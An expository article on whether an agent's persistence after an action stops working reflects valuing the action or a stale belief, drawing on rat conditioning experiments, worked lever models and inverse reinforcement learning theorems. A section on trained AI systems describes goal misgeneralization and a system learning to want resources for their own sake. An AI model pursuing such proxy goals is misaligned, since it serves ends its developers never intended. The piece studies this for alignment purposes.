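# Why an agent's persistent behavior cannot by itself reveal whether it values the action or believes the action still works

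## What persistence after a broken link is, and why its cause matters

In the study of learning, an agent persists when it keeps performing an action that no longer produces the outcome it used to, or no longer makes that outcome more likely. The agent may be an animal, a person or a computer program. In the textbook case, a hungry rat gets food for days by pressing a lever. Then the food stops, and the rat keeps pressing.

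In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner recalled discovering the effect by accident. When his food dispenser jammed, the rat kept pressing the lever without getting food, and the recorder traced the presses as they became less frequent. At first he treated the jams as defects and hurried to fix them, but later he disconnected the dispenser on purpose.

The rat may keep pressing after pressing stops producing food because it values pressing itself, whether or not food follows. Or it may be pressing to get food, wrongly believing that pressing still works. Both explanations fit the behavior, and it is hard to say what evidence would favor one over the other.

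Each explanation adapts the usual account of action, in which an agent acts because of a belief and a desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a rat that presses a lever because it believes that food will follow and because it wants food. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the psychology of action, gives two criteria for goal-directed action, a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. If the persistent rat has a false belief, it still wants food and still believes that pressing brings it, but that belief is out of date. If it values pressing, it desires the press itself and need not have any belief about food. Habit is a third explanation. As Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues define habit in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, the situation triggers the press directly, without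 the rat anticipating what the press will bring.

### The terms

An action's *contingency* is the probability of an outcome with the action minus the probability without it. Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, trained rats until a lever press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a food pellet, while not pressing produced none. The contingency was 0.05 − 0 = 0.05.

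An experimenter can bring that number to zero in two ways. In *extinction* the action no longer produces the outcome. No pellets come whether or not the rat presses the lever, so the contingency is 0 − 0. In *contingency degradation* the outcome comes equally often whether or not the agent acts. Halbout and colleagues divided the session into one-second periods and delivered a pellet with probability 0.05 in any second without a press. A press had the same probability of producing a pellet, so the contingency was 0.05 − 0.05. In extinction the rat only has to notice that the food has stopped. Under degradation pellets keep arriving, some of them right after a press, and the rat has to work out that they would have come anyway.

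In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the agent without changing what it knows about the link between action and outcome, then tests whether it still acts. Halbout and colleagues let each rat eat its fill of one kind of pellet for an hour, then returned it to the levers for five minutes, during which pressing produced no pellets. They withheld the pellets because a rat that earned one and found it unappealing would be learning something new, and they wanted the rats' choices to rest on what they had learned before.

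An action's *intrinsic value* is the worth an agent places on it apart from any outcome the agent expects from it. A rat that would press a lever even in a box where no food had ever appeared may place intrinsic value on pressing. An action's *instrumental value* is the worth it has because of the outcomes the agent expects from it. Since this value depends on the agent's expectations, pressing a disconnected lever keeps its instrumental value for a rat that presses only to eat, as long as the rat believes that pressing still brings food.

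How long that lasts depends partly on the rat's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence. Here, the prior is usually the rat's belief in the contingency at the moment the link breaks. A rat trained on a 1-in-20 lever is used to long runs without a reward. Even when the lever works, twenty presses in a row will go unrewarded more than a third of the time, so a confident rat has little reason to give up after twenty presses on one that has stopped working.

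The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when the lever is out, the rat might press it nine times in ten and otherwise sniff around. A *reward function* describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The rat's might assign 1 to eating a pellet, and the open question is whether it assigns 0 or a positive value to pressing the lever. *Transition beliefs* are the agent's probabilities for what will happen after each action, such as the rat's 5 percent probability that a press will produce a pellet.

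*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Here, an observer would use a log of the rat's lever presses to infer how much a press is worth to the rat. That worth is *identifiable* if the log and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. An observer might be able to infer it if they know how the rat turns worth into pressing and can assume the rat knows the lever no longer works. Without the assumption about what the rat knows, many values fit the same log.

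Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same data. Suppose one rat believes each press of a lever has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a pellet, while another knows the lever no longer produces pellets but values pressing it as much as a twentieth of a pellet. Each press is worth the same to both rats, so if they are otherwise alike, they will behave the same way as long as their beliefs and values don't change.

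### Why the question arises for trained AI systems

Training by reward strengthens whatever the system did on the way to the reward, and much of what it did was only a means to that reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests as a rule of thumb that, other things equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Many tasks require the system to acquire resources first, so training on them could repeatedly reinforce acquiring resources until the system wants resources for their own sake. The paper compares this with people, who evolved a desire for social approval because approval was correlated with reproductive success.

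The reward function itself can also treat a means as an end. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze what happens when the learning method ignores this and treats each choice as a sign of what the person finds rewarding in itself. In their simplest case, with unlimited data and choices between single steps, the learned reward for a state equals all the reward the person hopes for from that state onward, plus a constant. A state that is useful only because it leads to something good can therefore get a reward of its own.

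Their smallest example has three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal beyond the stepping stone gives a large reward M, after which the agent must wait a long time in the common state before it can try again. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is M/20. If the wait is much longer than twenty steps, the agent gets the most learned reward by staying on the stepping stone. This is the worst it can do under the true reward, because it receives −1 at every step. An onlooker would see the agent stay on the stepping stone without ever reaching the goal, and could easily suppose that it still expects the stepping stone to lead there.

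*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one version of this problem, *goal misgeneralization*, as an agent learning to pursue a goal that earns high reward in its training environments but not outside them. Persistence after a broken link looks like a natural test for it, because a system that still collects resources once they are no longer good for anything would seem to want them for their own sake.

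But a system that still expected the resources to pay off would collect them too. The literature is often careful to word this neutrally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes policies as behaving "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", which leaves the cause of the behavior open. The training history doesn't identify the cause either. According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but which internal objectives this creates in the model, if any, is a separate question.

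### What hangs on the answer

The two explanations predict different behavior. An agent that acts on a false belief should stop once it gets convincing evidence that the link is broken, while an agent that values the action itself should continue, because it was not acting for the outcome. Similarly, feeding a rat until it wants no more pellets should stop it from pressing if it presses to get pellets, but should make little difference if it values pressing itself. Many agents will persist for both reasons, and a rat that does should press more slowly, but not stop, when it learns that the link is broken.

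The two causes also call for different remedies. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Now suppose these vegetables do nothing for her health. An assistant that thinks she eats them for her health should tell her so, but if she simply likes the taste, she has no reason to change her dinner when she finds out.

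With an AI system, the wrong remedy may do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a program that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Improving the predictions is likely to help if they are at fault, but it can make matters worse if the scoring is biased, because the program then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. A developer would make this mistake by attributing a system's persistence to a false belief and improving its predictions when the system in fact valued the action.

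Telling the agent that the link is broken and watching what it does can reveal what it values only if the agent is convinced. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a similar test for distinguishing beliefs from desires. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the agent has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to endure and move the agent to change the world. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) offers counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, so his belief endures as Smith's account says a desire should. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, and then her desire for them to win disappears, as the account says a belief should.

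Sobel and Copp trace the problem to the evidence used in the test. If the evidence is a mere appearance, the agent may dismiss it, as an experienced driver dismisses the puddles that seem to lie on a hot dry road. If the agent has to accept the evidence, the test presupposes a belief, which is the kind of state it was meant to explain. Sobel and Copp are criticizing a definition, and an experiment can tolerate some circularity that a definition cannot. But to conclude anything from a rat that keeps acting after being shown that the action no longer works, the experimenter still has to know that the rat now believes this.

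An agent that fails to take in such news is not necessarily malfunctioning. Yon and colleagues describe models of the brain in which an agent weighs its predictions against incoming evidence based on how reliable it thinks each is. When the evidence is noisy, or the world has long been stable, it can be sensible to give the prediction more weight, and the prediction then hardly changes.

Some proponents of these models would go further and reject the distinction between desire and belief, because they think a desire is itself a kind of prediction. On this view, the hungry rat predicts that it will press and soon be full, and it presses to make those predictions come true. Yon and colleagues resist this view, partly because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to perform actions that they believe have no effect. Such people are hard to describe without distinguishing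 what they believe from what motivates them.

Three claims are easy to confuse here. Someone who accepts the first may conclude that behavior is useless as evidence, and someone impressed by a well-designed experiment may forget what the experimenter had to assume.

1. Persistence alone does not settle whether an agent values an action or believes that it still works. Laboratory vocabulary can hide this. *Translational tests involving non-reward* notes that researchers take persistent unrewarded responding, relative to controls, as a sign of impaired extinction, and warns that several distinct mechanisms may contribute to it. In *Rats Lacking the Dopamine Transporter Display Inflexibility in Innate and Learned Behavior*, normal rats cut their efforts when pressing stopped paying, and rats without the transporter, a protein that clears the signaling chemical dopamine, did not. They may have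 been slow to learn that the food had gone, or the pressing itself may have held them. The amount of pressing is compatible with either.

2. Further behavior can settle the matter, but only under stated assumptions. If a rat stops pressing once it is full of pellets, it was probably pressing for pellets, provided that the meal changed the worth of the pellets and did not simply make the rat sluggish. Halbout and colleagues could guard against that particular worry by offering two levers with two kinds of pellet and spoiling only one, since a sluggish rat should slow down on both.

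3. An observer with nothing but behavior to go on cannot check some of those assumptions. A second lever can rule out sluggishness. It is much harder to see which further lever would show that a rat has registered the news and presses anyway, because whatever the rat does with that lever will again depend on what it believes and what it wants.

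## A worked example: one lever-presser, two explanations

Imagine an agent in front of a lever. Each press costs it some effort, c, and it presses whenever

w + v·D > c.

The intrinsic value of a press is w, and the value of a pellet is v. D is the contingency the agent believes in, which may differ from the real one. The instrumental value of a press is therefore v·D. We set c = 1 and v = 10, so one pellet offsets the effort of ten presses.

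Now the experimenter disconnects the lever. A *valuer*, with w = 2 and D = 0, knows that no pellets will come and presses anyway, because 2 is more than 1. A *believer*, with w = 0, cares only about pellets. It is sure that pellets never come without a press, so its D is the probability it assigns to a press producing one. That probability is 0.5 at the moment of disconnection, so a press is worth 5 to the believer. Both agents press, and their behavior stays the same until the believer's D drops to 0.1.

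Psychologists use rules of this form for real animals. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) models a rat's tendency to press as I·g + h, where g is the strength of the learned link between pressing and food, I is 1 if the rat still wants the food and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the strength of the rat's habit of pressing. The rat is more likely than not to press when the sum passes a threshold. The habit term h has the same role in this rule as intrinsic value has in the lever model. A test that measures w by watching the agent press would give the same number if the pressing came from habit, so the valuer could just as well be an agent with a strong habit.

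### How long a false belief can last

The believer isn't certain that the probability is 0.5. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty, because its two parameters act like counts of rewarded and unrewarded presses. With a Beta(30,30) belief, the believer expects a pellet with probability 30/60 and is 95 percent sure that the true probability lies between about 0.37 and 0.63. Each unrewarded press adds one to the second count. After n unrewarded presses in a row, the believer expects a pellet with probability 30/(60 + n), which makes the next press worth 300/(60 + n). That stays above the cost of 1 until n reaches 240, so the believer makes 240 unrewarded presses and then stops.

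A 200-press test therefore cannot separate this believer from the valuer, because both press at every opportunity. By the end of the test, the believer's estimate has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.115, but a press is still worth 1.15. The test would distinguish a believer with a Beta(3,3) prior much earlier. That believer also starts out expecting half its presses to produce a pellet, but it has a tenth as much evidence behind that expectation, so it stops after 24 presses.

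A longer test can rule out more believers. In this model, a believer with a Beta(a,a) prior stops after 8a presses, so 2,000 presses would expose any believer with a below 250. But if the agent is still pressing when the test ends and the experimenter doesn't know its prior, it may be a valuer or a believer with a larger a.

Stopping is also ambiguous. Suppose an agent knows that the lever no longer works but tires of pressing it, so that w starts at 5 and falls as 300/(60 + n). It will stop after 240 presses, just as the Beta(30,30) believer does, and their records will be identical. To conclude that an agent stopped because its belief changed, an observer must assume that w stayed the same.

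In Perez and Dickinson's theory, a rat can also stop pressing without revising its belief that pressing produces food. The rat learns this link from how its rates of pressing and of food have varied together over the last few minutes. Once its memory of those minutes contains no food, the rat has nothing to compute, so g stays at its last value. Meanwhile, h falls with each unrewarded press until the rat stops pressing.

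Two hundred and forty presses seems like a lot, since a lever that works half the time would fail ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tries. The number is so high because the agent estimates the lever's probability of working by counting, which, as *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* points out, assumes that the probability hasn't changed. The Beta believer never considers that the lever might have broken, so every old success keeps counting in the lever's favor.

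An agent that accepts the lever might break gives up much sooner. Suppose it knows that a working lever produces a reward half the time, and it assigns a 1 percent probability that the lever broke just before the current run of failures. After eight failures, it puts the probability that the lever still works at 0.28, so a press is worth 1.4. After nine, the probability is 0.16, a press is worth 0.8, and the agent stops.

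Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, treats extinction as this kind of change detection. The animal has to decide whether a single unchanging probability describes its rewards better than one that dropped at some point. On this account, an animal used to less frequent rewards should take longer to stop, roughly in proportion. The breakage-aware agent behaves this way, since it would have stopped after 18 presses instead of 9 if its lever had produced a reward a quarter of the time. Gallistel reproduces data showing a similar proportionality in pigeons.

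Outside the laboratory, failure is often normal. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) cites success rates of about 30 percent for hunting hyenas and 14 to 38 percent for leopards, and interprets persistence after a lost reward as part of an adaptive search. So an agent that has often failed may keep pressing for a long time because it reasonably believes the lever still works. In the lever model, agents that all begin by expecting a pellet half the time stop after 9, 24 or 240 presses. An observer who doesn't know how the agent learns can't say how much pressing is too much for a false belief to explain.

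These calculations also ignore the value of exploring. After 24 failures, the Beta(3,3) believer expects the next press to exactly break even. If that press produced a pellet, the agent's estimate would rise from 3/30 to 4/31, and later presses would be worth 1.29 each. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a reason to try a little longer. If levers sometimes get repaired, it also has a reason to come back and check.

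Gallistel suggests that some mice in his laboratory were doing this. In their training, a lever slid out ten seconds before each pellet arrived. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon gave up poking their noses into the food hopper, but they went on pressing the lever for much longer. A mouse that expected food would presumably have checked the hopper, so it is hard to explain the pressing by a belief that food was still coming. Gallistel's explanation is that the mice were sampling a food source to find out how far it had declined and for how long. If he is right, the pressing was still a means to food rather than something the mice valued in itself.

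### Beliefs that no length of test will correct

The believers so far could see that the pellets had stopped. Suppose instead that the agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that pellets are still dropping into a closed store that it can open after the experiment. If they are, each press yields a pellet half the time; otherwise, pressing yields nothing. The expected gain from a press is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, so the agent presses.

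It will never learn better while the store is shut. The agent is certain to see no pellet whether or not the store is filling, so seeing none leaves the probability where it was:

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

The ten-thousandth press is worth 1.5, the same as the first.

Researchers in reinforcement learning face this problem with programs that can earn rewards without observing them. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The program can observe a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Otherwise it still receives the reward, but it observes only a symbol meaning that the reward is unobservable. Many programs explore by optimism, which means they start with a high estimate for everything and lower each estimate when the reward they observe falls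 short of it. In this corridor, an optimistic program takes the near coin, can't observe the reward, and so keeps its high estimate and takes the near coin again. It doesn't push the button, because it has learned that the button carries a penalty and its estimates for both coins are already high.

Parisi and colleagues solve this with a program that deliberately returns to whatever it has tried least, including the button. This works only if the program can observe each reward in at least some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers rewards that may never be observable and adopts a different standard, minimax-optimality, which means doing as well as possible if the unseen rewards are as bad as they could be. An agent that followed this rule at the lever would assume the store was empty and stop pressing. Whether an agent presses can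 therefore depend on how it handles uncertainty, as well as on what it believes and wants.

An observer could offer the agent a look inside the store. Without looking, the believer expects to gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 per press. After looking, it would press only if the store was filling, so it would gain 4 per press with probability 0.3, or 1.2 on average. The look is therefore worth 0.7 for each press it could still make. A valuer would gain nothing by looking, because it would press either way. An agent that gives something up to look is probably pressing for the pellets, unless it is just curious. But a believer might also refuse the look, like the optimistic program that never pushes the button.

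Contingency degradation creates a different difficulty because the agent still receives pellets. Suppose a pellet comes with probability 0.5 in each second, whether or not the agent presses. An agent that presses every second learns how often pellets come when it presses, but never how often they come when it doesn't. A believer that started out sure that pellets never come without a press will keep D = 0.5 indefinitely and keep pressing, even though pressing makes no difference.

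The belief needn't be that extreme. If q is the probability the agent assigns to a pellet coming without a press, it presses as long as 10 × (0.5 − q) is more than 1, or q is below 0.4. An agent that starts with q = 0.35 presses every second and never finds out it is wrong. One that starts with q = 0.45 leaves the lever alone, sees the pellets come anyway and soon corrects its belief.

The same thing can happen to people. In the experiment described in *Illusion of Control*, the outcome came regardless of what the subjects did. Subjects told to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion that they controlled it. Those told to find out scientifically how much control was possible responded about half the time and judged their control accurately. *Illusion of Control* interprets this to mean that frequent responding kept the first group from learning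 that the outcome would have come anyway. But the instructions may also have changed how people reasoned about what they saw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding less often.

Forced pauses can undo the false belief. The experimenter retracts the lever for a second at a time while pellets keep coming at the same rate. Suppose the agent starts with a Beta(1,9) prior for q. It then expects a free pellet one time in ten, and a press is worth 4. After 30 pauses and 15 free pellets, its estimate of q is 16/40 = 0.4. A press is now worth 1, so the believer stops pressing, while the valuer resumes whenever the lever comes back.

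With people, the experimenter can ask for pauses. *Obsessive–compulsive disorder patients have a reduced sense of control* describes a light-bulb task in which experimenters tell participants that it is in their interest to press on some trials and not on others, so that they learn what happens when they don't press.

Many animal experiments don't need forced pauses, because the animals pause on their own and get free outcomes when they do. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1980 experiment by Hammond, the first to degrade the contingency for rats that could press at any time. The rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned earlier.

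The rats might have pressed less because they were busy eating the extra food. Balleine and Dickinson addressed this in a later experiment. They degraded the contingency as Halbout and colleagues had, making the probability of food 0.05 with or without a press. Some rats got free food of the kind they were working for, and others got a different kind. Rats given the kind they were working for pressed less, although both groups had free food to eat.

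Pauses can correct the agent's belief only if the agent takes them as showing what would happen if it left the lever alone. But a retracted lever is a visible change, and the agent could conclude that food is free while the lever is away but has to be earned once it returns. Gershman, Blei and Niv propose in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* that animals sort their experiences into groups, each with its own hidden cause. This would explain why an animal that has stopped responding to a cue in a new box often starts again when it returns to the box where it was trained. On their account, it learned that the cue brings no food in the new box and kept its old expectation for the original one. Similarly, an agent that grouped pauses separately could get free pellets during every pause and still believe that it has to press for food whenever the lever is present.

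Perez and Dickinson's theory makes a different prediction about a rat that hardly ever pauses. The rat learns the link between pressing and food by comparing how the two vary, and steady pressing gives it little variation to compare. Its g therefore declines even while pressing works, and habit takes over. A steady presser could produce the same record of presses with a false belief that never gets corrected, as in the lever model, or with a belief that has become weak and no longer does much to drive its pressing, as in Perez and Dickinson's theory.

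### Measuring the highest cost the agent will bear

The experimenter can raise the cost of pressing until the agent stops, instead of watching whether it presses at one cost. The highest cost the agent will bear is w + v·D, the sum of the two kinds of value. One measurement can't separate them, but the experimenter can measure again after making pellets less valuable. With a rat, the experimenter might stiffen the lever to raise the cost and feed the rat to lower v.

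Suppose the experimenter takes measurements at v = 10, 4 and 0, keeping the tests short enough that the agent's beliefs don't change:

| Agent | v = 10 | v = 4 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure believer (w = 0, D = 0.5) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Pure valuer (w = 5, D = 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed agent (w = 2, D = 0.3) | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

All three agents stop pressing at the same cost when pellets are worth 10, but their stopping costs diverge as v falls. If we plot each agent's stopping cost against v, the points lie on a straight line with slope D and intercept w. Two measurements determine D and w, and the third checks that the line is straight. Real animals don't switch abruptly from always pressing to never pressing, so in practice the experimenter would look for the cost at which the animal presses half the time.

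The measurement at v = 0 is an outcome devaluation test. Perez and Dickinson describe an early one by Adams and Dickinson, in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, repeating this until the rats refused it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

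The calculation depends on v being 0 when the experimenter thinks it is. If a supposedly worthless pellet is still worth 3 to the pure believer, the believer will press at a cost of 1.5, and the experimenter will mistake this for intrinsic value. *The evaluation of devaluation* discusses a similar case, in which researchers tried to devalue tobacco by letting smokers have their fill. The smokers kept responding at high rates to cues for it. They knew they would want cigarettes again later, so getting more was still worthwhile. The paper also notes that in a study by Gera and colleagues, participants classified as insensitive to the outcome had rated the devalued outcome as more appealing than other participants did.

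The agent must also have registered the devaluation. In the procedure that *Investigating habits* describes, animals experience the devalued reward before returning to the lever, so that they know about the change. Researchers can check part of this directly. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one of two flavors of liquid food for 45 minutes before each test, either the flavor they had earned by pressing or the other one. The researchers confirmed that the mice drank similar amounts both times, which makes the two tests comparable but doesn't measure how much the mice still wanted either flavor.

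Changing v might also change w. A rat with D = 0 will produce 5, 2 and 0, exactly like the pure believer, if it enjoys pressing more when hungry than when full and its w is always half of v. Devaluing one of two foods, as Adams and Dickinson did, helps because it leaves the rat's general hunger alone. Even so, a drop in pressing should count as evidence of a belief only if the belief caused the drop. *Actions and Habits* includes this in its belief criterion, which requires the effect of changing the outcome's value to depend on the link between action and outcome.

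### Outcomes the experimenter has not thought of

Consider an agent that places no value on pressing and knows that the lever produces no pellets. It presses because it expects, with probability 0.5, some other outcome worth 10 to it, such as a drink of water or attention from the experimenter. The most effort it will put in is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Making pellets less valuable doesn't change this, so its results are 5, 5 and 5, the same as the pure valuer's.

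With more than one possible outcome, the highest cost the agent will bear becomes

w + v·D + u₁·D₁ + u₂·D₂ + …

where each u is the value of some other outcome and each D is the contingency that the agent believes in for that outcome. Devaluing the pellets removes v·D. What remains is the intrinsic value of pressing plus the value of every other outcome that the agent believes pressing will bring. Behavior in the test doesn't show how many such outcomes there are. The original question also comes back, since the agent's belief in one of these other outcomes may itself be false or out of date.

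In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues raise this problem for research on human habits. Psychologists usually call a behavior habitual if it persists both when the value of its outcome changes and when its effect on that outcome changes. De Houwer and colleagues argue that these tests are valid only if they are sensitive enough and target the outcomes that might be controlling the behavior. For example, a person who keeps pressing a button for worthless points may want to finish the task or please the experimenter.

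Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) think this way of arguing can go too far. They criticize the view that all behavior, including habits, serves some goal. They discuss a professor who kept using an old entrance when he meant to use a new one. A defender of this view can say that a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode the new goal. However many goals researchers rule out, a defender can always propose another, so in practice no experiment could refute the view.

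This is a good reason not to accept another goal just because someone can think of one. But it doesn't show that the experimenter's list is complete, and a claim that no experiment can refute may still be true of a particular agent. Naming specific outcomes and testing them is more useful. Suppose an agent still accepts a penalty of up to 5 for pressing the lever once pellets are worthless, and still 5 after it drinks its fill of water, but only 2 after the experimenter leaves the room. The experimenter's attention accounted for 3 of the 5, if leaving changed nothing else the agent cared about. The remaining 2 could be intrinsic value or the value of an outcome nobody has tested yet. Each failure to find another outcome makes intrinsic value more plausible. How much more depends on what else the agent could plausibly have wanted, which the experimenter has to judge from its biology or training.

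If the lever clicks when the agent presses it, the agent may be pressing for the click, and the experimenter can test this by silencing the lever. It is harder, even in principle, to test whether the agent is pressing for the feel of the press, because the experimenter can't remove that feeling without changing the action. It is also unclear whether an agent that presses for that feeling wants an outcome or values the action for its own sake.

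### Comparing the tests

If the agent is a person, or an AI system that understands language, the experimenter can try telling it that the lever no longer works. If a believer with D = 0.5 thinks this is true with probability t, its D falls to 0.5 × (1 − t) and a press is worth 5 × (1 − t). It will keep pressing unless t is at least 0.8. So a believer that thinks the news is 75 percent likely to be true keeps pressing, just like a valuer that fully believes it. A valuer may instead stop because it takes the news as a polite request to stop.

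Raising the cost can also make an extinction test more informative. The Beta(30,30) believer will accept a cost of up to 5 per press at the start of extinction, but only up to 1.15 after 200 unrewarded presses. The valuer will accept up to 2 throughout. Measuring these limits occasionally would distinguish the two agents within 200 presses, which a fixed cost of 1 could not do. The experimenter would still have to rule out an agent whose enjoyment of pressing fades at the same rate as the believer's expected reward.

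In the table below, the valuer has w = 2 and D = 0. The believer has w = 0 and starts with D = 0.5, except under forced pauses, where it starts with D = 0.4.

| Test | What the valuer does | What the believer does | What the inference needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer extinction | Keeps pressing | Stops after 24 presses with a Beta(3,3) prior or 240 with Beta(30,30), but may never stop if it suspects unseen pellets | The agent can see whether pellets come, the test outlasts its prior, and w does not fade with repetition |
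| Forced pauses while free pellets continue | Presses again when the lever returns | Stops once it puts the chance of a free pellet at 0.4 or more | The agent takes the pauses as showing what happens whenever it does not press |
| Devaluation | Keeps pressing | Stops | The agent has registered the devaluation, pellets are now worthless to it, and it expects no other outcome worth pressing for |
| Telling the agent that the lever is dead | Keeps pressing | Stops if it gives the news a probability of at least 0.8 | The agent believes what it is told and does not take it as a request to stop |
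| Raising the cost at several pellet values | Stops at a cost of 2, whatever pellets are worth | Stops at a cost of v·D, which falls as pellets lose value | The experimenter knows v each time, w does not change with v, and the agent expects no other outcome |

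## Theorems on recovering rewards and beliefs from a policy

An observer of the lever sees only how often the agent presses it. Several theorems show that even a complete, error-free record of everything the agent might do in every situation it meets would not let the observer separate what the agent believes from what it values.

### Counting the unknowns

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in one of several states and takes one of several actions. It receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, then moves to a new state with probabilities that also depend on both. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The agent plans using the probabilities it believes, so P(s′|s,a) denotes the probability it assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in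 state s, whether or not that belief is true.

Suppose a rat's dish is either empty or holds one pellet. When the dish is empty, the rat can press a lever, which gives a reward of −1 and which the rat believes has a 0.5 chance of filling the dish. Or it can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the dish empty. When the dish holds a pellet, the rat eats it whether it presses or waits, gets a reward of 10, and the dish is empty again. The discount factor is 0.9.

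Real agents don't always take the best action, so many of the theorems assume a *softmax* policy, in which better actions are more likely. If pressing is worth d more than waiting, counting later rewards, the rat is e^d times as likely to press as to wait. When the dish is empty, it presses 93 percent of the time. Economists derive this rule by supposing that the agent always does what it likes best but has passing whims that the observer can't see. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning suppose instead that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that for suitably distributed whims the two accounts give the same choice probabilities, so no record of behavior can distinguish them.

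This rat's policy has only two free numbers, its probability of pressing when the dish is empty and when it is full. The policy depends on up to four rewards, one for each action in each state, and on four transition beliefs, the rat's probabilities that the dish will hold a pellet next after each action in each state. With the discount factor, that makes up to nine unknowns. The gap widens in larger problems. With ten states and three actions, the policy has 20 free numbers and there are 301 unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula that yields 11 unknowns for the two-state case, because it counts only two of the rewards but all eight transition probabilities, although each pair must sum to one.

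A policy by itself places no restriction on the agent's beliefs. Counting alone does not prove this, since a few numbers can sometimes restrict many unknowns.

### A reward that fits under any beliefs

Let V(s) be the total the agent expects from state s onward, including the bonus for unpredictability, and let Q(s,a) be the total it expects if it takes action a first. A softmax agent satisfies three equations:

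Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Kang proves that these equations have exactly one solution for any bounded rewards and any beliefs if γ is less than 1.

Let π be any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. An agent whose reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), follows π whatever it believes about the effects of its actions. If V(s) = 0 in every state, the first equation gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s), because the beliefs only multiply zeros. The second gives V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which is consistent with the assumed value, and the third gives the policy π(a|s).

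This works because rarer actions earn a larger bonus for unpredictability, which exactly makes up for their lower reward. All actions therefore have the same total value and no state is better than any other, so it doesn't matter where the agent thinks its actions lead. For the rat, pressing is worth about 2.6 more than waiting under this reward, since log(0.93/0.07) is about 2.6. A rat with these rewards is a softmax version of the valuer. It presses an empty-dish lever 93 percent of the time whether it thinks the lever works, is dead or is connected to something else.

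Rawat and Rust call this a trivial way to fit behavior perfectly and note that it generally differs from the true reward. But some methods in use come close to it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe that many methods implicitly take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, as if the agent never looked ahead. If a rat pressed a working lever only to eat, such a method would assign a high reward to the pressing itself.

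The log-policy reward computed from a rat's behavior before its lever breaks predicts the same rate of pressing whatever the rat believes. A drop in pressing after the break would therefore refute this reward, but if the rat carries on exactly as before, the reward explains its behavior throughout, whether or not the rat has noticed the break.

### Why rewards stay uncertain even when beliefs are known

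Suppose the observer does know what the rat believes. Many rewards still fit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to change an agent's rewards without changing its best policy. The method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

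γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the term for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and the best plan remains the best. Kang proves the same for softmax policies.

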